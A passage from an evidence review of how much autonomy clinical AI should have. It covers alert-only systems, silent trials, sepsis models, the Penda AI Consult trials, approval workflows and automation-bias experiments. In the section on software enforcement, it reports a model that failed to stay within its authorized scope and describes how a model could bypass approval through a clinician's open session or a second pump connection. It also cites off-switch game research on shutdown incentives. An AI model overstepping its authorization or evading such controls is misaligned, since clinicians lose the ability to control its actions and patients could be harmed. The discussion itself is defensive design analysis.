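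The answerable person risks becoming a scapegoat. Chiodo and colleagues borrow Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a faulty machine and so allows it to stay in use. They think people who can only proceed or halt are particularly likely to suffer from fatigue and automation bias (accepting a machine's output without enough checking), and to lack the courage to stop the process. A nurse who approves 40 pauses in one night may be only nominally answerable for them.

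Giving the person a larger role doesn't fully solve this. Chiodo and colleagues describe an unavoidable trade-off: arrangements in which people and machines work through a problem together are easier to explain, but they make it harder to say clearly who is responsible.

Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer needs an adequate understanding of the system, the self-control to act on their own judgement, the power to intervene, and intentions that fit the purpose of oversight. A clinician who receives a report at the bedside probably meets these conditions more easily than one who receives a yes-or-no request on a phone.

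But someone can answer for a system without approving each case. A cardiologist can answer for the settings of an implanted defibrillator, and a hospital could answer for the limits on its pumps, whatever the law decides about liability. So this premise is a good reason to name a responsible person, but a fairly weak reason to prefer one mode over another.

### An illustration in numbers

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. All of its numbers are invented. The variables are:

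- *p*, the chance that a proposed action is right
- *B*, the benefit of a right action
- *H*, the harm of a wrong one
- *c*, the share of wrong proposals that the clinician catches
- *r*, the share of right proposals that the clinician wrongly rejects
- *d*, the share of the benefit lost to delay

The average value of each proposal, compared with having no system, is

$$V_{\text{alone}} = pB - (1-p)H$$

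$$V_{\text{activation}} = p(1-r)(1-d)B - (1-p)(1-c)H$$

Approval reduces the benefit through wrong rejections and delay, and reduces the harm by catching mistakes. If *B* = 10, *H* = 4, *c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.1, a right proposal is worth 8.1 with approval instead of 10, and a wrong one causes 0.8 in harm instead of 4. The last column shows the results if clinicians catch only 30% of wrong proposals.

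| | Acting alone | Activation, *c* = 0.8 | Activation, *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.2 | −1.20 | 0.98 | −0.62 |
| *p* = 0.9 | 8.60 | 7.21 | 7.01 |
| Average of the two | 3.70 | 4.10 | 3.20 |

Acting alone is better when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{cH}{B\,[1-(1-r)(1-d)]}$$

With *c* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 3.2 / 1.9, or about 1.68, so the two modes cross near *p* = 0.63.

Suppose the hospital thinks that *p* is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.9. Activation then does better on average, by 4.10 to 3.70. Both formulas are straight lines in *p*, so only the average of *p* matters, and here that average is 0.55, which is below the crossing point. Uncertainty by itself therefore doesn't favour caution. If the two possibilities were 0.5 and 0.9, the average would be 0.70 and acting alone would do better.

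Uncertainty does make it valuable to learn *p*. A hospital that learns *p* can keep the approval step if *p* is 0.2 and remove it if *p* is 0.9. This policy is worth 4.79 on average, more than either fixed policy. Letting the system act alone would also reveal *p*, but if *p* were 0.2, patients would lose 1.2 per proposal while the hospital was learning.

The result is very sensitive to *c*. If clinicians catch only 30% of wrong proposals and *p* is 0.2, activation is worse than having no system. It breaks even when they catch about half. Delay can also reverse the result. If *c* is 0.8 but waiting loses half the benefit, the crossing point falls to about 0.37, and acting alone gives better results on average.

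The same model can treat reporting as a slower but better-checked form of approval. Suppose the nurse has to walk to the bed, which loses 30% of the benefit, but then catches 95% of mistakes. Reporting is then best when *p* is below 0.25, activation is best between 0.25 and 0.63, and letting the system act alone is best above that.

Horvitz derived a similar structure for LookOut, with one threshold between doing nothing and asking the user, and another between asking and acting. Users' answers about whether they want to schedule a meeting are right almost by definition, but a nurse can be wrong about a patient, so the clinical model needs *c* and *r*.

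Theorists have studied a related problem in which a robot can act, or can wait and let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) shows that the robot has an incentive to leave the switch working if it is uncertain what the person wants and the person is somewhat rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this to people whose rationality is limited, and proves that the robot then leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. The clinical model behaves similarly. If *p* were 1, requiring approval from a reviewer who sometimes rejected right proposals could only reduce the value, in this case from 10 to 8.1. The uncertainty in these games is about a person's wishes, though, whereas on a ward it is mostly about the patient's condition.

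The clinical model probably makes approval look better than it is, because it holds *c* fixed. Clinicians who have seen a system get 50 proposals right may well check the next one less carefully.

### How long the starting point lasts

The argument supports starting with reporting or activation when the hospital doesn't know *p*, clinicians can catch a good share of the mistakes, and patients can safely wait. It doesn't hold on a ward where nobody can respond, or where everyone approves actions without checking them.

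The argument also doesn't support a permanent rule. If the hospital's records show that *p* is 0.9, patients in the illustration lose a benefit of 1.39 for each further proposal that waits for approval. If the records show that *p* is 0.2, the hospital should keep the approval step, or improve or remove the system. A hospital that begins with reporting should therefore decide in advance when it will review the evidence and what result would change the mode. Otherwise the system may stay in its first mode because nobody has reviewed it.

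### Reversibility

The same system might propose pausing an opioid infusion and starting a new drug. If the pause is a mistake, a nurse can restart the infusion and the patient's pain should ease again, but nobody can remove a mistaken dose of the new drug from the patient's body. Some drugs, including opioids, have antidotes, but the patient then needs a second treatment to correct the first.

In the illustration, reducing *H* from 4 to 1 lowers the crossing point from 0.63 to about 0.30, and increasing *H* to 40 raises it to about 0.94. So a hospital might reasonably let the system pause opioids by itself while requiring approval for new drugs.

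Whether an action can be undone is a separate question from how much harm it does, though. An unnecessary blood test cannot be undone but usually does little damage. A stopped blood-pressure drug can be restarted with one press, but a few minutes without it could cause a lasting injury. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which concerns software agents in general, keeps reversibility separate from severity and from the model's confidence. It sorts actions into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default its software requests approval for R2 to R4.

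For patients, it also matters whether anyone will notice the mistake in time. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* uses the term "recovery margin" for the remaining opportunity to correct a course of care. The margin has at least three parts:

- biological reserve: whether the patient's body and the treatment window still allow an effective correction
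- operational reserve: whether monitoring, review and rescue can happen in the time available
- epistemic reserve: whether enough reliable information remains to recognize the problem and choose a response

A patient's body can usually tolerate a wrongly paused opioid. But if the alarm fails and nobody visits for three hours, the ward has little ability to correct the mistake in time, and the patient spends those hours in pain even though the pause was reversible.

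*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review article, argues that human oversight is most meaningful before high-consequence or irreversible actions, and that a nominal review at the end is a poor substitute. This also suggests saving clinicians' attention for those actions. If clinicians have to approve every trivial and reversible action, they may have less attention left for irreversible ones, such as giving a drug.

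### What intensive-care clinicians asked for

Some clinicians would rather get information from a system and choose the action themselves. A doctor whom Clark and colleagues interviewed in Bristol was "really uncomfortable being recommended an action by the system" and preferred to see the data and then decide. The same doctor worried that a list of three options would hide a fourth. Another doctor would trust a list of factors supporting a patient's discharge more than a system that kept repeating that the patient could go. A nurse thought colleagues would accept "options available to you" more readily than "you should do this".

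These clinicians didn't object to being prompted. One nurse considered alerts a useful trigger to think about something rather than an annoyance. The evidence is thin, however, because Clark and colleagues spoke to only three resident doctors and four nurses, and no consultants, in a single round of interviews lasting about 35 minutes.

Other groups have more mixed views. *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion* found that perfusionists, who run the heart-lung machine during surgery, were happy with recommendations as long as they were optional and unobtrusive. In the interview study *Bridging perspectives*, an AI expert said radiologists would like a tool to completely take over the tedious measuring of tumours. The doctors in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues valued AI that confirmed a plan based on guidelines, but some were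 frustrated when the display offered options no reasonable doctor would choose.

Clinicians' preferences may also differ from what helps them. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency, surgical and critical-care providers 12 simulated trauma cases and asked them to decide, under time pressure, whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. When a display summarized the patient's information and then recommended an action, the providers' odds of deciding correctly were 1.8 times as high as with no AI, although a quarter of the recommendations were wrong. The summary alone gave no detectable improvement. But the difference between the two displays wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that information alone is worse.

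The combined display was also the most popular, but 12 participants ignored the recommendations, while 18 considered them. Some worried that ignoring the AI could cause legal trouble or distrust within the team.

The timing of a recommendation may matter more than the choice between information and recommendations. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had already answered. In 31 decisions, a participant had the right answer before a wrong recommendation appeared, and only two of those answers changed. In another 12 decisions, the participant first answered after seeing the wrong recommendation, and six of those answers were wrong. The numbers are small, but they fit with how one doctor in the sepsis study wanted to work, looking through the case before seeing the AI's assessment.

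## What silent trials and alert-only systems have shown

Hospitals have used alert-only systems for decades, so there is a fair amount of evidence about starting with systems that only report. Researchers have found it much easier to show that alerts improve prescriptions and notes than to show that they improve patients' health. They have also found that a system can look accurate by one measure while another shows that it gives staff more alerts than they can handle.

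### How a silent trial runs

Hospitals can measure a system's accuracy before any clinician relies on it by running a silent trial, which some call shadow mode. It usually goes like this:

1. Engineers connect the software to the live record and lock the model, so that every result comes from the same version.
2. The software runs at the moment when it would run in real use, with whatever data the record holds by then, and logs its output.
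3. Clinicians treat the patients as usual without seeing the output.
4. Once the outcomes are known, researchers compare them with the log and count correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases.
5. The hospital sets the alert threshold. If the log holds raw scores, staff can replay several thresholds on the same patients and see how many alerts each would have produced.
6. Staff list the failures, such as missing data, late results and patients unlike those the model learned from.

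Step 2 is the main advantage over a test on old records, in which a researcher can easily feed the model a blood result that reached the ward hours after the decision.

Researchers at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, ran a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes the trial, which covered 1,052 admissions over six months. The model made each prediction on admission, the hospital stored it where clinicians couldn't see it, and the researchers checked the results every month. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes how another group used the silent phase of its software test to choose configuration settings and prepare a safety case, a document arguing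 that a system is safe enough to use.

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists several things to check besides accuracy, including delays, performance in subgroups of patients, and calibration (whether about 20% of the patients given a 20% risk go on to have the event). *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* adds stress tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by a metal implant.

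No standard sets how long a silent trial should last or what it should measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, who found that researchers use different terms, report different things and have no formal guidance. A vendor's statement that its product has passed a silent trial therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how long the trial lasted and what it measured.

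### What hidden output cannot show

A silent trial can't show how clinicians will respond to alerts, because they don't see any. In actual use, they might ignore a correct alert, follow a wrong one, or see the alert after they have explained a different plan to the patient.

Their response can also make correct alerts look false, as in the earlier case of the nurse who rouses the patient. In the example of 114 alerts, 16 were correct. If nurses prevented the condition in eight of those 16 patients, the positive predictive value in the hospital's records would fall from 14% to 7%. If engineers retrained the model on those records, it could rate such patients as low risk.

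Hospitals therefore need a small live study after the silent one. DECIDE-AI, which Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, is a guideline for reporting such early studies. Researchers who follow it describe how accurate the system was, how clinicians used it, how well it fitted into the work, and what errors and harms occurred. The guideline covers only reporting, so following it doesn't make a system safe. Live studies are needed because, as *Dimensions of Human-Machine Combination* explains, researchers can judge the combination of clinician and tool only if they ask clinicians to respond to the tool.

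A silent phase can still help measure how clinicians respond to alerts if the hospital keeps it as a baseline. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* (Steele, Eisert and colleagues, 2005) describes such a study at a clinic in Denver. Software checked drug orders against laboratory results, with its alerts hidden for 17 weeks and then shown for 21 weeks. When it displayed an abnormal result, clinicians abandoned 10.9% of the orders. But they had abandoned 5.6% of such orders while the alerts were hidden, so about half of the abandonments would have happened without the alerts.

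The Denver alerts worked better as reminders to order a test. When a relevant laboratory result was missing, clinicians ordered the test 62% of the time with the alert visible, compared with 43% before clinicians could see the alerts. Reviewers found probable or definite drug harm in 12 of 116 charts before the alerts became visible and 2 of 47 afterward, too few cases to tell an improvement from chance.

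### Sepsis alerts in US hospitals

Sepsis is an obvious target for an alert because early treatment can save lives and the first signs are easy to miss. Hundreds of US hospitals have installed a sepsis model from Epic, the health records vendor.

The best-known test of the first version is now mainly of historical interest. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues studied 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the threshold they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Of the stays it flagged, 12% involved sepsis.

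Even those figures overstate the model's usefulness, since an alert helps only if clinicians haven't already noticed the problem. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays it flagged.

Epic has since replaced that version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. The old version's was 0.63 at Michigan, and random guessing would give 0.5. The researchers still found a low positive predictive value, a high alert burden and large differences between institutions. They advise each hospital to run its own validation.

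How can a model with such a good score produce so many false alerts? Part of the answer is that sepsis is uncommon, and part is how researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) evaluates the new version in two ways:

| | Counting each hospital stay once | Counting each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.86 | 0.62 |
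| Positive predictive value | 14.5% | about 4% |

The model recalculates its score throughout a stay. Counting each stay once shows whether it can identify patients who develop sepsis at some point, but a nurse checking the screen sees a single prediction. When each prediction was counted separately, there were roughly 24 false alerts for every true one. A hospital should ask for the per-prediction figure before it buys a system, because that figure determines the staff's workload.

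### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

The most encouraging results for a machine-learning system came from TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, in two 2022 studies at five US hospitals. Henry and colleagues reported that clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated. Adams and colleagues studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Adjusted in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the rest.

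This comparison is between prompt responses to alerts and slow or absent ones. Every patient in it had an alert, so it doesn't measure the effect of having TREWS. A clinician may respond quickly because the ward is well staffed or because the case is straightforward, and either could improve survival on its own. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were, but couldn't adjust for everything that makes a clinician respond quickly. The system's lead scientist also founded a company that sells it.

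A trial in Saudi Arabia that used a silent system as the control gives stronger evidence. In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (2024), Arabi and colleagues ran an alert on 45 wards in five hospitals. They hid it everywhere at first, then revealed it on one group of wards after another, in random order. Among about 60,000 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower, in relative terms, when clinicians could see the alerts. This design requires researchers to adjust for other changes over the same months, which here included the Covid pandemic.

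The Saudi alert used a simple score based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, which a nurse could work out by hand. This fixed rule has the best evidence that a sepsis alert saves lives. The evidence for several more sophisticated models consists only of accuracy figures or observational comparisons. The trial didn't compare the rule with such models, so it doesn't show that simple rules are better. The benefit must also have depended on what the staff did after an alert.

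### An AI second opinion in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, see most patients and diagnose them on their own. Since 2024, Penda has given these officers AI Consult, a language model that generates comments on their notes and plans. The officers then decide whether to change anything.

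In the first version, clinicians had to click a button to ask for advice. Penda's staff checked 100 cases early on and found no unsafe advice. A panel of physicians later reviewed 1,469 cases for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) and judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. If the true rate had been 7.8% all along, the chance of finding none in the first audit would have been about one in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, so whether a silent trial or an audit finds unsafe output depends heavily on who is judging.

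Clinicians made the final decisions, but they didn't filter out all of the bad advice. Harmful recommendations appeared, in whole or in part, in the final notes of 67 of those 115 cases, although follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. In 62% of all cases, clinicians changed nothing in response to the software.

The second version runs in the background and checks the record each time the clinician finishes a section. Green means no concerns, and yellow marks a comment that the clinician can open. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a prompt led a clinical officer to listen to a baby's heart. She heard a whoosh, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect that she says she would have missed on any other day.

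*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this version in 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each clinic to see the output, and ran the software silently for the others. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to then rated a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians who saw the output made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of their patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

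The improvement in the error figures may partly reflect fuller notes rather than better care, because the physicians rated written notes and the software prompts clinicians to write more in them. The ratings were also not very consistent, as two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly more often than chance would predict. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on notes alone. At two clinics in Nigeria, physicians on site examined the patients whose care plans they were comparing, and laboratory tests provided a further check.

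Penda could measure the effect of showing the alerts by comparing clinicians who saw them with the silent group. At first the effect was very small, and 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved. After Penda improved the software's reliability, coached its clinicians, and told each of them how they ranked against their peers, the share fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among the others. The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the final check of the treatment plan was green.

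Running the alerts silently also raised an ethical problem. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the silent group. The software had logged several red alerts to check the heart and lungs more closely, which the clinician couldn't see. An infant in the AI group died too, early in the study, when red alerts weren't reliably visible. No one can know whether a visible alert would have saved either patient. But hiding output becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates that it is useful, and *Transforming sepsis management* raises the same problem of consent for silent sepsis systems. A hospital could reduce the risk by deciding in advance how long the silent phase will last.

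### The randomized trial at Penda

The next study, also at Penda, mainly tested whether patients get better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis.

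Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this effect was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 45% lower to 8% higher).

The raw and adjusted figures point in opposite directions, which is unusual. One likely reason is that many clinics split their patients unevenly between the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients do worse at some clinics than at others, the raw figures partly reflect differences between clinics.

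Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. They estimated five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients. But the trial makes a large benefit unlikely in these clinics, which already had regular audits and feedback.

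Notes improved again, as did reviewers' ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans. Antibiotic prescribing for the conditions the researchers checked didn't change detectably. Six patients died and 27 were hospitalized. Independent reviewers didn't attribute any of these events to the software, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

In a review of 1,000 red alerts, an expert panel rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28% of cases, which suggests that the problem was usually how clinicians responded to the alert, and that some of the benefit may have been lost there.

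The effect may have been modest partly because the researchers added no incentives to use the software, whereas Penda had coached its clinicians heavily in the 2025 study. The trial also began in the same network four days after that study ended. Clinicians in the 2025 study had learned to avoid triggering red alerts, so if some of them were in the trial's control group, they may have kept the habit and narrowed the difference between the groups.

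### Sixty-nine studies of prescribing alerts

Research on older, simpler alerts also shows a gap between better decisions and better health. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies of alerts that appear while a clinician is prescribing. The alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Only 11 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls, less kidney damage or a shorter stay in intensive care. One found more infections after surgery, and in another a near hard stop, an alert that is very difficult to override, delayed some patients' treatment.

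The reviewers counted favourable studies rather than estimating an average effect, because the studies were too different to combine. This method gives a tiny improvement as much weight as a large one. Most of the studies were also weak. Of the 56 that weren't randomized, 89% found better prescribing, but only 12 allowed for seasonal changes. Of the 13 randomized trials, 62% found an improvement. More rigorous studies often give less favourable results, as they did here, though 13 trials are too few to be sure the difference is real.

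Alerts can also speed up doctors' responses without changing patients' outcomes. Lin, Kang and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of warfarin therapy clinical outcomes*, studied a hospital in Taiwan that replaced phone calls with text messages when a blood test showed that a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, was at high risk of bleeding. The share of senior doctors who followed up within a day rose from 25% to 46%, but rates of major bleeding and clotting didn't change significantly. Because the doctors had already been getting the warnings by phone, the study tested faster alerts and provides little evidence about having no alerts at all.

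### When there are too many alerts

A report-only system can't change a patient's care itself, but it can still do harm because each alert takes staff time away from other patients. At 24 false alerts for every true one, a nurse who spent five minutes on each alert would take just over two hours to find one patient with sepsis.

Nurses and doctors don't actually spend those two hours. They learn that most alerts are false and start to dismiss them quickly, including the true ones. A more sensitive system can therefore help fewer patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system raises 100 alerts a week, of which 30 are true, and that staff act on 80% of the true ones, so they help 24 patients. The hospital then lowers the threshold. The system now raises 400 alerts a week and finds 45 true cases, but staff act on only 40% of them, so they help 18. In a silent trial, the lower threshold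 would have looked better, because it finds more cases and staff don't see the alerts, so they can't start to dismiss them.

The number of alerts can also rise without anyone changing the software. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients who set off an Epic sepsis alert each day rose from 9% to 21% when Covid arrived. The model was responding to a new disease that resembled sepsis, and the added alerts came when staff had the least attention to spare.

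Penda's developers ran into several of these problems while building AI Consult. Early on, it raised red alerts whenever a patient's history was incomplete. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but clinicians couldn't have supplied them all without changing how they worked, so Penda relaxed the threshold. In testing, acknowledging one red alert could also trigger another check and another red alert, in a loop. Before the developers added the green tick, clinicians who saw no alert waited in case one was about to appear.

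Clinicians may stop looking for what the software has missed after a reassuring signal, which is a form of automation bias. An alert can also lead to unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics for a patient who doesn't have sepsis.

Hospitals can limit the burden by interrupting clinicians only for the most serious alerts, as Penda does, or by silencing repeat alerts for a patient someone has just assessed. They can also track how often an alert changes what the clinician does. Penda did this and found in the first month that clinicians were leaving most red alerts unresolved, even though reviewers considered the alerts generally good.

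## Approval before action, and how often it catches errors

When clinicians at Penda ignored an alert, the patient's treatment did not change. If the software had instead prepared a treatment and asked for approval, a clinician who had stopped reading the requests could have started the wrong treatment by pressing a button. An approval step therefore catches errors only when clinicians check what they are approving. Hospitals can design the step so that clinicians are able to check properly, and researchers have run a fair number of experiments on how often clinicians notice an AI's errors.

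### What a valid approval contains

Liu and Liu require authorization that is explicit, informed and specific to the case, which leaves the practical details open. A hospital would need at least the following:

- a named person who has the authority to give this order and knows that the decision is theirs
- one patient and one action, with the dose and duration written out
- the evidence for the action, and whatever is missing or doubtful
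- enough time to judge it
- a refusal that takes no more effort than an approval
- an expiry, so that the approval lapses if the patient's state changes
- a record of what the person saw and decided, and when

If a request goes to a whole team, each member may assume someone else has checked it. If approving takes one press and refusing takes a typed justification, a tired nurse has a reason to approve.

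According to a summary in Duke Health's *Comment*, Van de Sande and colleagues set conditions for oversight much like those of Sterz and colleagues and add time to assess the system's output. Chiodo and colleagues list failures caused by the process rather than the person, such as late notification and too little time to react, which a better-trained nurse can't correct.

A list of the gaps in the evidence may be the hardest item for designers to provide. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, describe software that tries to provide one. In one case, a 68-year-old on continuous oxygen had lung cancer that seemed to have returned. The software listed what was still unknown, including whether a tissue sample would confirm the recurrence and whether the patient's lungs could tolerate radiotherapy.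 It then linked the possible answers to next steps: going ahead with local treatment, switching to a gentler option, or holding back and reassessing.

Wang and colleagues tested the software offline with 250 physicians. A specialist panel had set out what a good plan for each case should cover. Plans written with the software scored 66 out of 100, plans written with a search tool that used the same knowledge base scored 61, and unaided plans scored 53. The score measures how complete a plan is on paper, not whether patients would do better. Several of the researchers work for the company that developed the software.

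### From proposal to release

Suppose that a patient on a morphine infusion has been breathing more slowly over the past hour, down from 14 breaths a minute to 9. This isn't yet an emergency, so there is time to ask someone. The software proposes halving the infusion from 2 mg an hour to 1 mg. With a well-designed approval step, the order would go through these stages:

1. At 2:10 the software writes the order as a draft, which the pump can't receive.
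2. The ordering software checks the draft against the patient's identity, the pump's identity and the prescriber's limits. If it can't tell which patient the pump belongs to, it discards the draft.
3. It sends the request to the nurse assigned to that bed, whom the hospital has authorized to lower opioid doses within those limits. If the nurse doesn't open the request within three minutes, it goes to the nurse in charge.
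4. The screen shows the breathing rate over the past hour and the current and proposed doses. It also shows two gaps: nobody has recorded how sleepy the patient is since 11 p.m., and the carbon dioxide sensor has given no reading for 20 minutes.
5. The nurse walks to the bed, finds the patient drowsy but easy to wake, refits the sensor and approves the order at 2:16. The refuse button is the same size and doesn't ask for a reason.
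6. The ordering software reads the patient's data again before it releases anything. If the dose has changed, or the breathing has moved outside the range that the nurse saw, the approval lapses.
7. The pump receives the new rate and confirms it. The record keeps the draft, the data on the nurse's screen, the nurse's name, the times and the patient's breathing over the next hour.

The sixth stage protects against a subtle mistake. If the patient's breathing has fallen to five breaths a minute by 2:16, halving the dose is no longer enough, but a nurse who has just approved it may believe the problem is under control. The ordinary alarm must also keep working while the request waits.

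None of these checks can confirm that the nurse went to the bed before approving.

### Why the ordering software should enforce the step

A developer could skip most of this and instruct the model never to change an infusion without a nurse's approval. Language models usually follow such instructions, but not always. A model could also misread a line in the notes, such as "OK to reduce morphine if drowsy", as the nurse's approval.

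It is safer to give the model permission only to write drafts. The ordering software releases a draft only after a person with the right authority has signed it from their own login. If the model ignores or misunderstands its instructions, the result is a bad draft instead of a changed dose. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

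Software enforcement can also fail. The model may be able to use a session that a clinician left open, or a second connection to the pump may bypass the ordering software, so the hospital has to check every route by which a command could reach the patient.

### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Software can also wait for approval before it gives a patient advice. AMIE is Google's experimental system for holding diagnostic conversations with patients. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, built a version that interviews the patient but leaves all individual medical advice to a doctor, who reviews the case later. The system may not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test, referral or lifestyle change tailored to that patient.

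One language model interviews the patient, and a second checks each reply for forbidden advice before the patient sees it, allowing up to three rewrites. Vedadi and colleagues added the second model because they considered instructions alone "an insufficient safeguard", especially when a worried patient presses for an answer.

After the interview, the doctor receives the full transcript, a structured note with the likely diagnoses and a plan, and a draft message to the patient. The doctor can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no diagnosis until the doctor has done one of these.

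The researchers tested the arrangement with actors playing patients in 60 text-based cases. For comparison, early-career doctors and a mixed group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants interviewed the same actors under the same restrictions. Experienced doctors then reviewed the cases without knowing who had done each interview.

The system avoided giving advice in 90% of its interviews, about the same as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and better than the early-career doctors (72%). In the other six interviews, a forbidden statement got through. The second model has to interpret free text, which is much harder than checking whether an order is signed. This is a good reason to put the firmest controls on orders.

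The reviewing doctors accepted the system's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases. Review took about 40% less time than doctors had spent on a full text consultation in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated the combined work of interviewer and reviewer higher when the system did the interview than when either group of clinicians did.

The reviewers' edits improved the system's diagnoses in about four of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. The independent physicians approved of the reviewing doctor's decision in only half of the system's cases, usually objecting that the doctor hadn't edited the note appropriately. The sign-off kept a doctor in charge, but on balance it seems to have made the diagnoses slightly worse. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were working under unfamiliar restrictions. The researchers also didn't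 plant any mistakes, so the study doesn't show how often a doctor would catch a dangerous one.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers test how often clinicians catch mistakes by showing them advice that is wrong on purpose. In a 2023 experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

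The least experienced radiologists picked the right category about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%. RSNA (2023), the radiological society that published the study, stressed that wrong advice could impair radiologists at every level of expertise.

These comparisons somewhat exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions, because they also include the benefit of right ones. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem in a randomized study published the same year by also measuring how well clinicians did alone. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points. Some clinicians also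 saw which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, and their accuracy still fell by about nine points. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites the study for the finding that visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm. This is a problem for any design that relies on the approver to spot a bad proposal from its explanation.

Experience may protect clinicians in some tasks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in brain scans. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 scans unremarkable without false AI marks, but only 7 of 30 when the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable in both cases. Nine readers are too few to conclude that senior clinicians are immune to AI errors, particularly since such errors did affect the senior radiologists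 in the mammography study.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify independently. A nurse can confirm slow breathing by watching the patient's chest, but has no quick way to check a forecast that the patient will deteriorate in six hours.

### Wrong answers from language models

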